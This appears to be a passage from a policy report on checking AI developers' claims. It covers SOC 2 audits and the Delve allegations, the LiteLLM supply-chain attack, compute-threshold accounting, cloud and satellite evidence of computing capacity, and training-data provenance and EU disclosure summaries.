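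None of these public descriptions mentions theft of model weights or says what kind of attacker the auditors considered. The certificates are still relevant to theft because the servers that answer customers' requests must hold a copy of the weights, and controls over those servers help protect that copy, though not copies kept elsewhere. SOC 2 auditors check whether controls operate as described, but they do not try to break in as an intelligence service would. A capable state could bribe an employee or use an unknown software flaw even if every control the auditor sampled worked. The certificates are therefore reasonable evidence that customer data is routinely protected, but weak evidence that the weights are protected from theft by a state. A customer with access to the full reports should check whether the system description includes the weights.

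### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that an auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that auditors had done little or none of the work behind hundreds of SOC 2 reports. The allegations concerned Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that sells software for preparing audits and introduces customers to auditors. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), who claimed to work for one of those customers, analysed draft reports linked from a leaked spreadsheet. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same nonsensical sentence about cloud infrastructure. All 259 Type 2 reports gave the same reason for not testing the response to security incidents, with the same word missing: "because there no security incidents". They also all stated that no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had even a 10% chance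 of losing a customer, the probability that none did would be about one in 700 billion.

According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked security tasks as complete for employees who had not done them.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fabricates evidence. It states that licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final reports, that the auditors provide the templates, and that pre-filled minutes are only starting points for customers to edit. Delve also argues that companies adopting the same standard controls will naturally have similar reports.

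This explains the shared lists of controls well. It does not explain identical test results, which should depend on what happened at each company. But the leaked files were drafts, and Delve says customers edit a draft before the auditors begin testing, so an auditor could have replaced the ready-made results with real ones. Settling the dispute would require the auditors' working papers or a large set of final reports, to show whether they did the tests. If they signed whatever they received, customers learned nothing from the reports.

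In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing some auditors from its network, offering free re-audits and halting automation that touched audit work. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet. That might discredit the leaker's motives, but it also supports the view that the spreadsheet was genuine. Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Kaushik's co-founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways".

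The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. Its usual check on audit firms is peer review, in which other accountants examine a firm's work once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where reviewers see signs of elevated risk, the guidance suggests comparing several of the firm's reports, often about five, and looking for identical tests and sample sizes. This change is sensible because a copied report can look normal on its own. Customers rarely see more than one report because they are confidential, and in Delve's case hundreds could be compared only after a leak.

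### From LiteLLM to Mercor

LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source library for connecting software to AI models, was one of the companies caught up in the dispute. TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed also cited a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of the library on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer trace the attack to Trivy, a free security scanner that other developers maintain. Their account gives the following sequence, with details from TechInformed and from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026):

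1. On 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system ran a compromised copy, because LiteLLM had not fixed ("pinned") the version it used.
3. All steps of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process.
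5. The malicious versions searched users' machines for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers.

PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch (2026), an outside user of the library, reported them first. Its researcher noticed them because a bug in the malicious code crashed a machine, so the quick discovery was partly luck.

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a data breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data and published samples. Nolan adds that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, so the steps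 between the LiteLLM attack and the claimed theft remain unconfirmed.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic had not commented publicly. A lawsuit alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The breach also worried the AI developers because Mercor may have held details of how each selects and labels training data. Since direct rivals had entrusted secrets to the same supplier, one breach could expose the secrets of all of them.

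### Would a sound audit have stopped the attack?

There is little evidence that, in these events, a worthless certificate let a careless company endanger the AI industry's secrets.

A thorough auditor might well have objected to LiteLLM's long-lived publishing passwords, which every step of the build could read. Restricting access to passwords is a basic security control, and doing so alone could have kept the attackers from publishing anything. An auditor would have had less reason to object to the unpinned scanner, because SOC 2 does not require companies to pin the versions of their tools, and supplier reviews tend to focus on companies with contracts rather than free software inside a build system. The auditor would probably have counted regular scanning with Trivy in LiteLLM's favour.

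Timing also limits what any audit could have done. The attackers compromised Trivy five days before they published the malicious LiteLLM packages, so an auditor reviewing the past year would not have seen it. The same campaign reached more than 1,000 companies' cloud software environments and the European Commission, according to The Next Web. Many of those victims presumably had competent auditors. A sound audit would have made the attack on LiteLLM somewhat less likely but probably would not have prevented it. The attack also does not show that LiteLLM's certificates were undeserved, because a company can pass an honest audit and still have its passwords stolen.

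Mercor also probably didn't rely on the certificates. Anyone can install the open-source library with a single command, without a contract or a security review, and LiteLLM offered its audit reports to customers on its paid enterprise plan. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software. If the SOC 2 report covered the hosted service, as such reports usually do, it may have been accurate about that service but irrelevant to the free library.

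### What each party could have checked

LiteLLM could have kept its publishing passwords away from the scanner and pinned the scanner to a known copy. Pinning by version label would not have been reliable, because the attackers also hijacked some of Trivy's version labels. A build system that requested a familiar version could have received a malicious one. Pinning by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file itself, avoids this problem because any change to the file changes the fingerprint.

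Companies that used LiteLLM could easily have protected themselves by pinning an earlier version of the library or by waiting a day before installing any new release, since the malicious ones lasted less than an hour. Waiting often delays security fixes, but a company can make exceptions for urgent ones. Users could also have compared the package on PyPI with LiteLLM's public source code, which did not contain the malicious additions. Checking who had published the package would not have helped, because the attackers used LiteLLM's own credentials.

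OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could not easily have inspected every library on Mercor's machines, but they could have asked Mercor how it installs outside software and tested the answer on a few machines. More usefully, they could have limited what could be stolen by telling contractors a project's purpose only when they needed to know it, and by requiring Mercor to delete finished work. Once a supplier has deleted data, the developer needs some evidence of the deletion but no longer has to trust the supplier's auditor about that data.

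Customers who receive a SOC 2 report can check the auditor as well. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises Delve's customers to verify the auditor's accreditation and get written confirmation that the auditor designed and ran its own tests. It also suggests comparing the report's conclusions with how the company's security actually works. An outside customer can do a little of this by asking for the documents behind the report. DeepDelver recalls that some large buyers never opened the company's report, while others asked for its latest risk assessment and the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack), which it had never had. The company lost several deals as a result. This is one anonymous account, but asking for these documents takes a buyer very little effort.

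LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would renew its SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications using Vanta, another compliance-software company, and would look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later confirmed that the SOC 2 renewal was complete and that an independent auditor had validated it. The notice does not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001, so a customer has to request the report to learn who signed it and whether it covers the new release process.

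The company also separated the stages of its build system and began signing its Docker images. It compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public source code and published their hashes. Anyone can download the same files and repeat the comparison.

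## Cloud records and outside estimates of computing power

Outsiders cannot recount the operations in a training run the way anyone can recheck LiteLLM's files. They must rely on the developer's figure, records that a cloud provider keeps for its own purposes, or estimates based on what they can see of the data center.

Lawmakers use the number of operations in a model's training because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and because models that took more computation have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect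 the model from theft, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is less capable than expected from the count. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times higher than the European one. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it counts computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as New York's and Illinois's do. The European threshold may already be too low to single out the most advanced models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one.

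### Two ways to count operations

In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. The first starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every token (a word or part of one), the total is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Many recent models are not dense and use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If a model uses a tenth of them, an outsider who knows only its total size will overestimate the computation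 about tenfold.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U its utilisation, the share of peak speed that the software achieves. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

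At 20% utilisation the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10²⁵. All three totals are above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so someone who knows the chips and the dates can classify this run without knowing the utilisation precisely. The run could reach California's threshold only at 64% utilisation. For a run twice as large, the same range of utilisation would give totals on both sides of California's threshold.

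The assumed peak speed can cause a bigger error. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the Commission's worked example assumes 989 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates data centre capacity, assumes 1,979 trillion, the chip's peak speed on less precise, 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists a figure twice as high again, which assumes a shortcut that most training does not use. Estimates based on the same chip-hours can therefore differ by a factor of four.

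### What goes into the total

The Commission wants developers to count nearly all the computation that contributed to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. A cloud provider cannot apply these rules from its own records, because its invoice for a month of failed experiments can be the same as for a month of successful training.

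The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith, which is below the European threshold, when it had actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer must document its assumptions, so an official who doubts a figure near the threshold can at least ask how the developer reached it.

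Even a correct total of training computation can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing thresholds ignore the computation a model uses when it answers. By sampling many answers or reasoning for longer, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations may reach an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models or enlarge one they already have. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not an adequate system of regulation on their own.

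### What a cloud provider can attest

A cloud provider has to know who is paying and how many chips each customer has reserved. It also measures electricity use and network traffic to keep the site running.

| Record | What the provider can attest | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Which company signed the contract and paid | Who used the machines, if the customer resold them |
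| Chip-hours | Number and type of chips, with dates | What share of peak speed the software achieved |
| Power | Roughly how hard the machines worked | Which calculations they performed |
| Network traffic | How much data moved between chips and out of the site | What the data was |

A cloud provider can't normally see the model, the data or the purpose of the work, because the customer runs its own software, and contracts and encryption limit what the provider can inspect. The pattern of use still gives some clues. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data with each other for weeks at a time, whereas answering users' questions takes more or less computing power depending on the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it would for customers.

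Billing records are most useful for setting an upper limit on the computing a developer used. A chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second needs about 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. If a developer rented fewer hours than that on such chips, it cannot have crossed California's threshold on those machines, however efficient its software was. The provider can attest to this without looking at the customer's work, but it can't rule out that the developer had other machines.

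Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and splits the run equally between two providers. It does the first half at one, copies the unfinished model to the other and continues. For a model of 500 billion parameters, the copy would be several terabytes, a modest transfer for a data centre. Each provider sees about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and can truthfully attest that it saw no run above 10²⁶. (Both would see the European threshold crossed.)

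A regulator with both sets of records could add them up if it knew that the two accounts belonged to the same developer. It still would not know whether the developer had trained one model or two, because two separate models of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would leave similar records, and neither would exceed California's threshold. The combined records would give the regulator good reason to question the developer, but it would need the developer's own logs to determine how many models were trained.

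### Owners, investors and resellers

Some developers own their data centres, so they have no cloud provider to ask. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database that covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026, SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, and Meta owns Prometheus, another of the five largest. Outsiders could ask the electricity supplier or the chip maker, but neither would know much about individual runs. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day, and a run that short would hardly show in a monthly electricity bill.

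In other cases the provider is a separate company but has a financial interest in its customer. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that serves Anthropic and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Oracle owns the chips at the site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. A supplier with one very large customer has reason to keep that customer satisfied, even without owning shares in it. Illinois bars financial ties between a developer and its auditor, but the auditor may still have to rely on records from a company that has such ties to the developer.

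These interests are more likely to affect a provider's judgement than its records of chip-hours. They could influence whether it sees a pattern of use as one large run or several small ones, or whether it investigates at all. The provider probably would not forge chip-hours, since that would mean falsifying invoices that its accountants also examine.

Resellers make the customer's identity uncertain. One company may own a building, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may rent the chips and then rent them out to someone else. The first two know their own customers but may never learn who trained a model. Epoch says the terms on which AI developers rent a particular data centre are often secret, so an outsider may not be able to trace who rents from whom either.

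### Rules for identifying customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require providers of AI computing to identify their customers, much as banks must. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Under such a scheme, the government would learn of dangerous projects earlier and could act against particular customers.

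In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and requiring the providers to report transactions that could lead to the training of large AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025. A separate executive order had introduced reporting for models above 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it. A draft House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), revived the idea of checking foreign customers.

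Export controls have become the more active route. They traditionally applied to chip shipments, so a company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That month, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access.

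In November BIS issued a rule that restricts remote access to chips by regulating the chips according to their use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign firms. These firms, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends licensing of the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closes loopholes that China had used "for years".

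Data centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and to question resellers that will not name their own customers. But the rule concerns foreign access, so it does not help confirm how many operations an American developer ran on American machines. Under the European and Californian thresholds, the developer must report, and no US rule in force appears to require its cloud provider to report the same run, so regulators have no routine second source for the count.

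Providers could meet a duty to report training jobs fairly easily, because the customers are few and the jobs last for weeks. Ansari points out that extending the duty to the use of finished models would be harder, since providers would have to sort through huge numbers of small, automated requests, and monitoring those requests would intrude on users' privacy.

### Estimates from satellites, permits and sales

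Epoch needs no cooperation from the developer to estimate how much computing power a site contains. It finds data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images, in which cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish them from warehouses. It then works in steps:

1. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat the units can remove.
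2. Since the electricity that computers use turns into heat, the cooling capacity indicates how much power they can draw.
3. Dividing that power by the consumption of one chip, with an allowance for other equipment, gives the number of chips. If Epoch does not know the type, it infers one from estimates of which chips the owner bought, assuming that they enter service about three months after sale.
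4. Multiplying by the chips' peak speed gives the site's capacity, which Epoch expresses in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit that stated the towers' water flow implied almost exactly the same figure. For each building at Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

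Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch's further analysis suggests that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

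Permits help because US operators normally need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, which pollute, and the application often states their number and size. However, companies sometimes change their plans or install much less backup power than the site can draw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch has published its calculations but not detailed instructions for interpreting the images. Another analyst could therefore repeat the arithmetic more easily than the count of cooling units.

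Chip sales provide a check on the total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch's sales database put the world's capacity in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The database relies on companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact figures are often unavailable. Sales figures can expose a claim to own more chips than a manufacturer could have supplied, but they do not show where the chips went or who rented them.

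These methods also work, with more guesswork, where official records are harder to get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, based partly on satellite images and partly on which chips Huawei had available.

### Which claims this evidence can refute

Outside estimates can refute some claims about buildings. A developer could not easily claim that a site was unfinished if images showed completed roofs and thermal cameras showed the cooling system running. If it said that a site could draw only 20 MW when an estimate based on the cooling equipment was 100 MW, ordinary error would not explain the difference, though it could explain a claim of 80 MW.

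A claim of "no undeclared large run" is much harder to refute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must both rule out hidden data centres and account for what the known ones did. The paper lists satellite images and open sources among "less robust" supplements to other methods, and they help mainly with hidden sites.

How much outside estimates help depends on the size of the training run. A site as big as Colossus 2, whose computers draw 1,246 MW by Epoch AI's estimate, would be difficult to hide from satellites. But a 90-day run that just reaches 10²⁶ operations needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. If these were as efficient as the chips at Abilene, they would draw about 13 MW. Epoch warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW, and estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's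 AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

A developer with a large known site would not need a hidden one to conceal a training run. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would use less than 0.3% of that. An estimate of computing power that may be wrong by a factor of 1.4 is too imprecise to show whether the run took place. Even perfect electricity readings would not distinguish the run from answering customers' queries. The images would look much the same with or without the run, so they should hardly change a reader's estimate of the probability that it happened.

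A denial is easier to check when the developer rents all its chips. An auditor could ask each listed provider how many chip-hours the developer used, then check the developer's accounts for payments to providers not on the list. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 28 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost about $56 million, which is difficult to leave out of a company's books. If the total number of chip-hours is below the limit, the denial is almost certainly true, but if it is above, the auditor has to find out what the chips were used for.

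For developers that own their chips, this is the main question from the start. Devices that log a chip's work, or cryptographic proofs of training, might eventually answer it. Employees who are willing to talk can already answer it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but the programmes' effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are.

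## Records of where training data came from

A training file rarely shows how the developer got it. Anthropic held pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* and a copy it had bought and scanned, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The judge excused the scanning but not the pirated copies, although the novel was the same. Anyone checking a claim about *provenance*, meaning where data came from and on what terms, therefore needs records made when the data was collected.

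### Five claims under one name

People use "provenance" for at least five claims, and a different person is the first to know whether each is true.

| Claim | Who knows first | How the fact reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The source was lawful | Whoever downloaded or copied the file | Logs from a scraper (software that collects web pages), or the description on a dataset host's page |
| The material is licensed | The rights holder and whoever signed the contract | A data broker's contract, often with a promise that the broker holds the rights |
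| People consented | Those who wrote the data or appear in it | A website's terms of service, or forms from a labelling contractor, which pays people to write or rate examples |
| Dangerous or abusive material is gone | Whoever ran the filter, and only for what it flagged | A filter report, or a line in the dataset's documentation |
| No customer data went in | The developer's own product and data teams | Internal settings and logs |

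Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists web pages, third-party datasets, some user data and data the company generates itself. The third-party datasets include ones that others have made "openly available". A dataset host can attest who uploaded a dataset and when, but it usually knows only what the uploader entered about the licence. Openly available datasets can contain pirated work. For example, anyone could easily download Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

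A developer can check the claim about customer data without asking anyone else, but outsiders need to know the exceptions. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* reports that, under terms that took effect on 25 September 2025, Anthropic may train on Claude.ai conversations unless the user switches this off. Even if the user does, Anthropic may process conversations flagged for safety review or sent as feedback. Its notice refers to users who have "opted into" training, so outsiders would have to know what those users were shown to judge whether they had really agreed.

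In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a developer reported its data workers' pay accurately. Regulators may have to wait for a complaint from a worker, supplier or rights holder who knows that a statement is false.

### From a worker's answer to a training set

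Suppose a developer pays a labelling contractor for medical questions with expert answers, and a nurse writes one of the answers. Its origin can get lost at several points:

1. The nurse types her answer into the contractor's website, which stores her account, the time and her agreement to the terms. If she copies a paragraph from a textbook, only she knows.
2. If the contractor has passed the job to a second firm, that firm holds her agreement. The developer has a contract with the first firm and may not know that the second exists.
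3. The contractor removes her name to protect her privacy and sends the answer in a large batch, with a record number. The developer can no longer trace the answer to her without the contractor's help.
4. The developer merges the batch with other datasets and converts everything to one format. If the format has no field for record numbers, the link to the contractor is gone.
5. Deduplication software finds a nearly identical answer from a scraped website and deletes one of the two. If the contractor's copy survives, the text appears in the records as licensed, although the developer also took it from the web without permission.
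6. A language model rewrites the answer in several styles to produce more examples. A search for the nurse's wording will not find these versions unless the developer recorded which text each came from.

Developers can track where their data came from when they have a reason to. The court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how Anthropic catalogued its books because repeated copies made its models memorise text and perform worse. Anthropic used hashes and ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published books. In 2022 its engineers compared five million books from one pirate library with the seven million that another offered, and downloaded only the two million they lacked. Recording the source of each text through steps 4 to 6 is no harder.

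It is harder to reconstruct what happened at the contractor, and keeping detailed records about workers also carries risks. A breach at Mercor exposed workers' biometric data and screenshots and led to at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*.

### What a signature adds

A supplier can protect its records by signing a *manifest*, a list that gives each file's hash and, ideally, its source, licence and date. Anyone with the supplier's public key can confirm that the supplier signed the list and that nobody has since changed it or the files.

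A standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, applies this idea to individual photographs, videos and other files. A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest, publicly called Content Credentials, that records the device or software and any edits. A program that edits the file later can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. But many websites strip manifests from uploads, and a screenshot does not preserve them. A picture without credentials may therefore be genuine, and a developer that used only pictures with credentials would have to discard most of the pictures on the web.

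Software companies use a related tool called a *build attestation*, in which the build system signs a statement of which inputs and instructions it used to produce a file. Users who required one would probably have rejected the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which bypassed the company's release process. A developer's data software could sign a similar statement whenever it merges, deduplicates or rewrites a dataset, so that an auditor could trace the nurse's answer back to the contractor's batch.

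With *model signing*, the developer signs the hashes of the finished weights. A customer can then check that a downloaded model is the one the developer released, but learns nothing about the training data. (Cryptographic proofs that a model was trained on a particular list of data would connect the two.)

None of these proves that a statement is true, and neither does the signature on an audit report. If a broker labels a pirated book "licensed" and signs the manifest, the signature will still pass every later check. But it makes it hard for the broker to deny having made the statement, which could matter in court.

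Someone still has to compare the label with the contract. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that developers must verify the information untrusted suppliers give them about training data, because it may contain mistakes or deliberate attacks. Confidentiality sometimes rules out direct access to the data, and they note that verifying the information without that access is still considered an "open problem".

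### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it may omit |
|---|---|---|
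| Public datasets | Names of "large" ones, with links where available | Names of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images and so on | Licensors, works and terms |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Other names; a general description is enough |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
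| User data | Whether there is any, and which services it came from | Amounts |
| Data from AI models | Names of the models, if on the market | The generated data itself |
| Commissioned human work | A description in the developer's own words | Names of contractors |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer with 34 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would be just under 3%. The developer reports the total amount of text as one of three bands, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range.

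Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it does not have to list the websites it contains. A small publisher may therefore be unable to tell, even from a complete and honest summary, whether a model was trained on its work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer publishers who ask.

The Commission defends these omissions as a balance between the rights of people whose work is in the data and developers' trade secrets. It says rights holders who license their work already know about their own contracts. That is a fair point about licensors, but it doesn't help a customer check the claim that all the data was licensed.

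The EU's AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office will not check whether particular works were in the training data. A developer could therefore satisfy the office with a complete form even if nobody has compared its most important statements with the dataset.

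Shen and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent from US food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began, and none from a major developer. Enforcement started on 2 August. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in inside knowledge that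 a form cannot supply.

AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which applies Blankvoort and colleagues' method, now lists 80 summaries and, on a preliminary count, 46 models that lack one. The lab gives models from Pleias, a small developer, its top grade, A+, for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The lab is grading the documents, so a developer could earn a good grade with a clear, detailed summary that was wrong.

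Most developers have not published everything the template requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without specifying which dated versions they had used. Anthropic's summary had no information about crawled domains, although Reddit had sued the company for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

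California's Assembly Bill 2013 is a weaker disclosure law. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, but it provides no template and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. Shen and colleagues expect penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A frank disclosure could help a copyright holder win far more than that, so a developer may reasonably decide that a vague one is cheaper. PYMNTS compared the disclosures of Anthropic and another developer and found that neither named any dataset.

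### Testing a model for a particular text

An outsider who distrusts a summary can try a *membership test*, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that was not in it.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) report a much better test of whether a fine-tuned model trained on a given text. The test focuses on the words that the model predicts wrongly. If fine-tuning has still raised the probability of the correct words, the model probably trained on the text. They tried the test on GPT-2, a small, old model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, it found 66.3% of the texts the model had trained on, compared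 with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

Suppose an author thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on her article. With these error rates, a positive result raises the probability to about 98.5%. A negative result lowers it only to about 25%, because the test misses a third of the texts that were in the data. If only 1% of the articles she tests were in the data, a positive result for any one of them raises the probability that it was included to just 40%.

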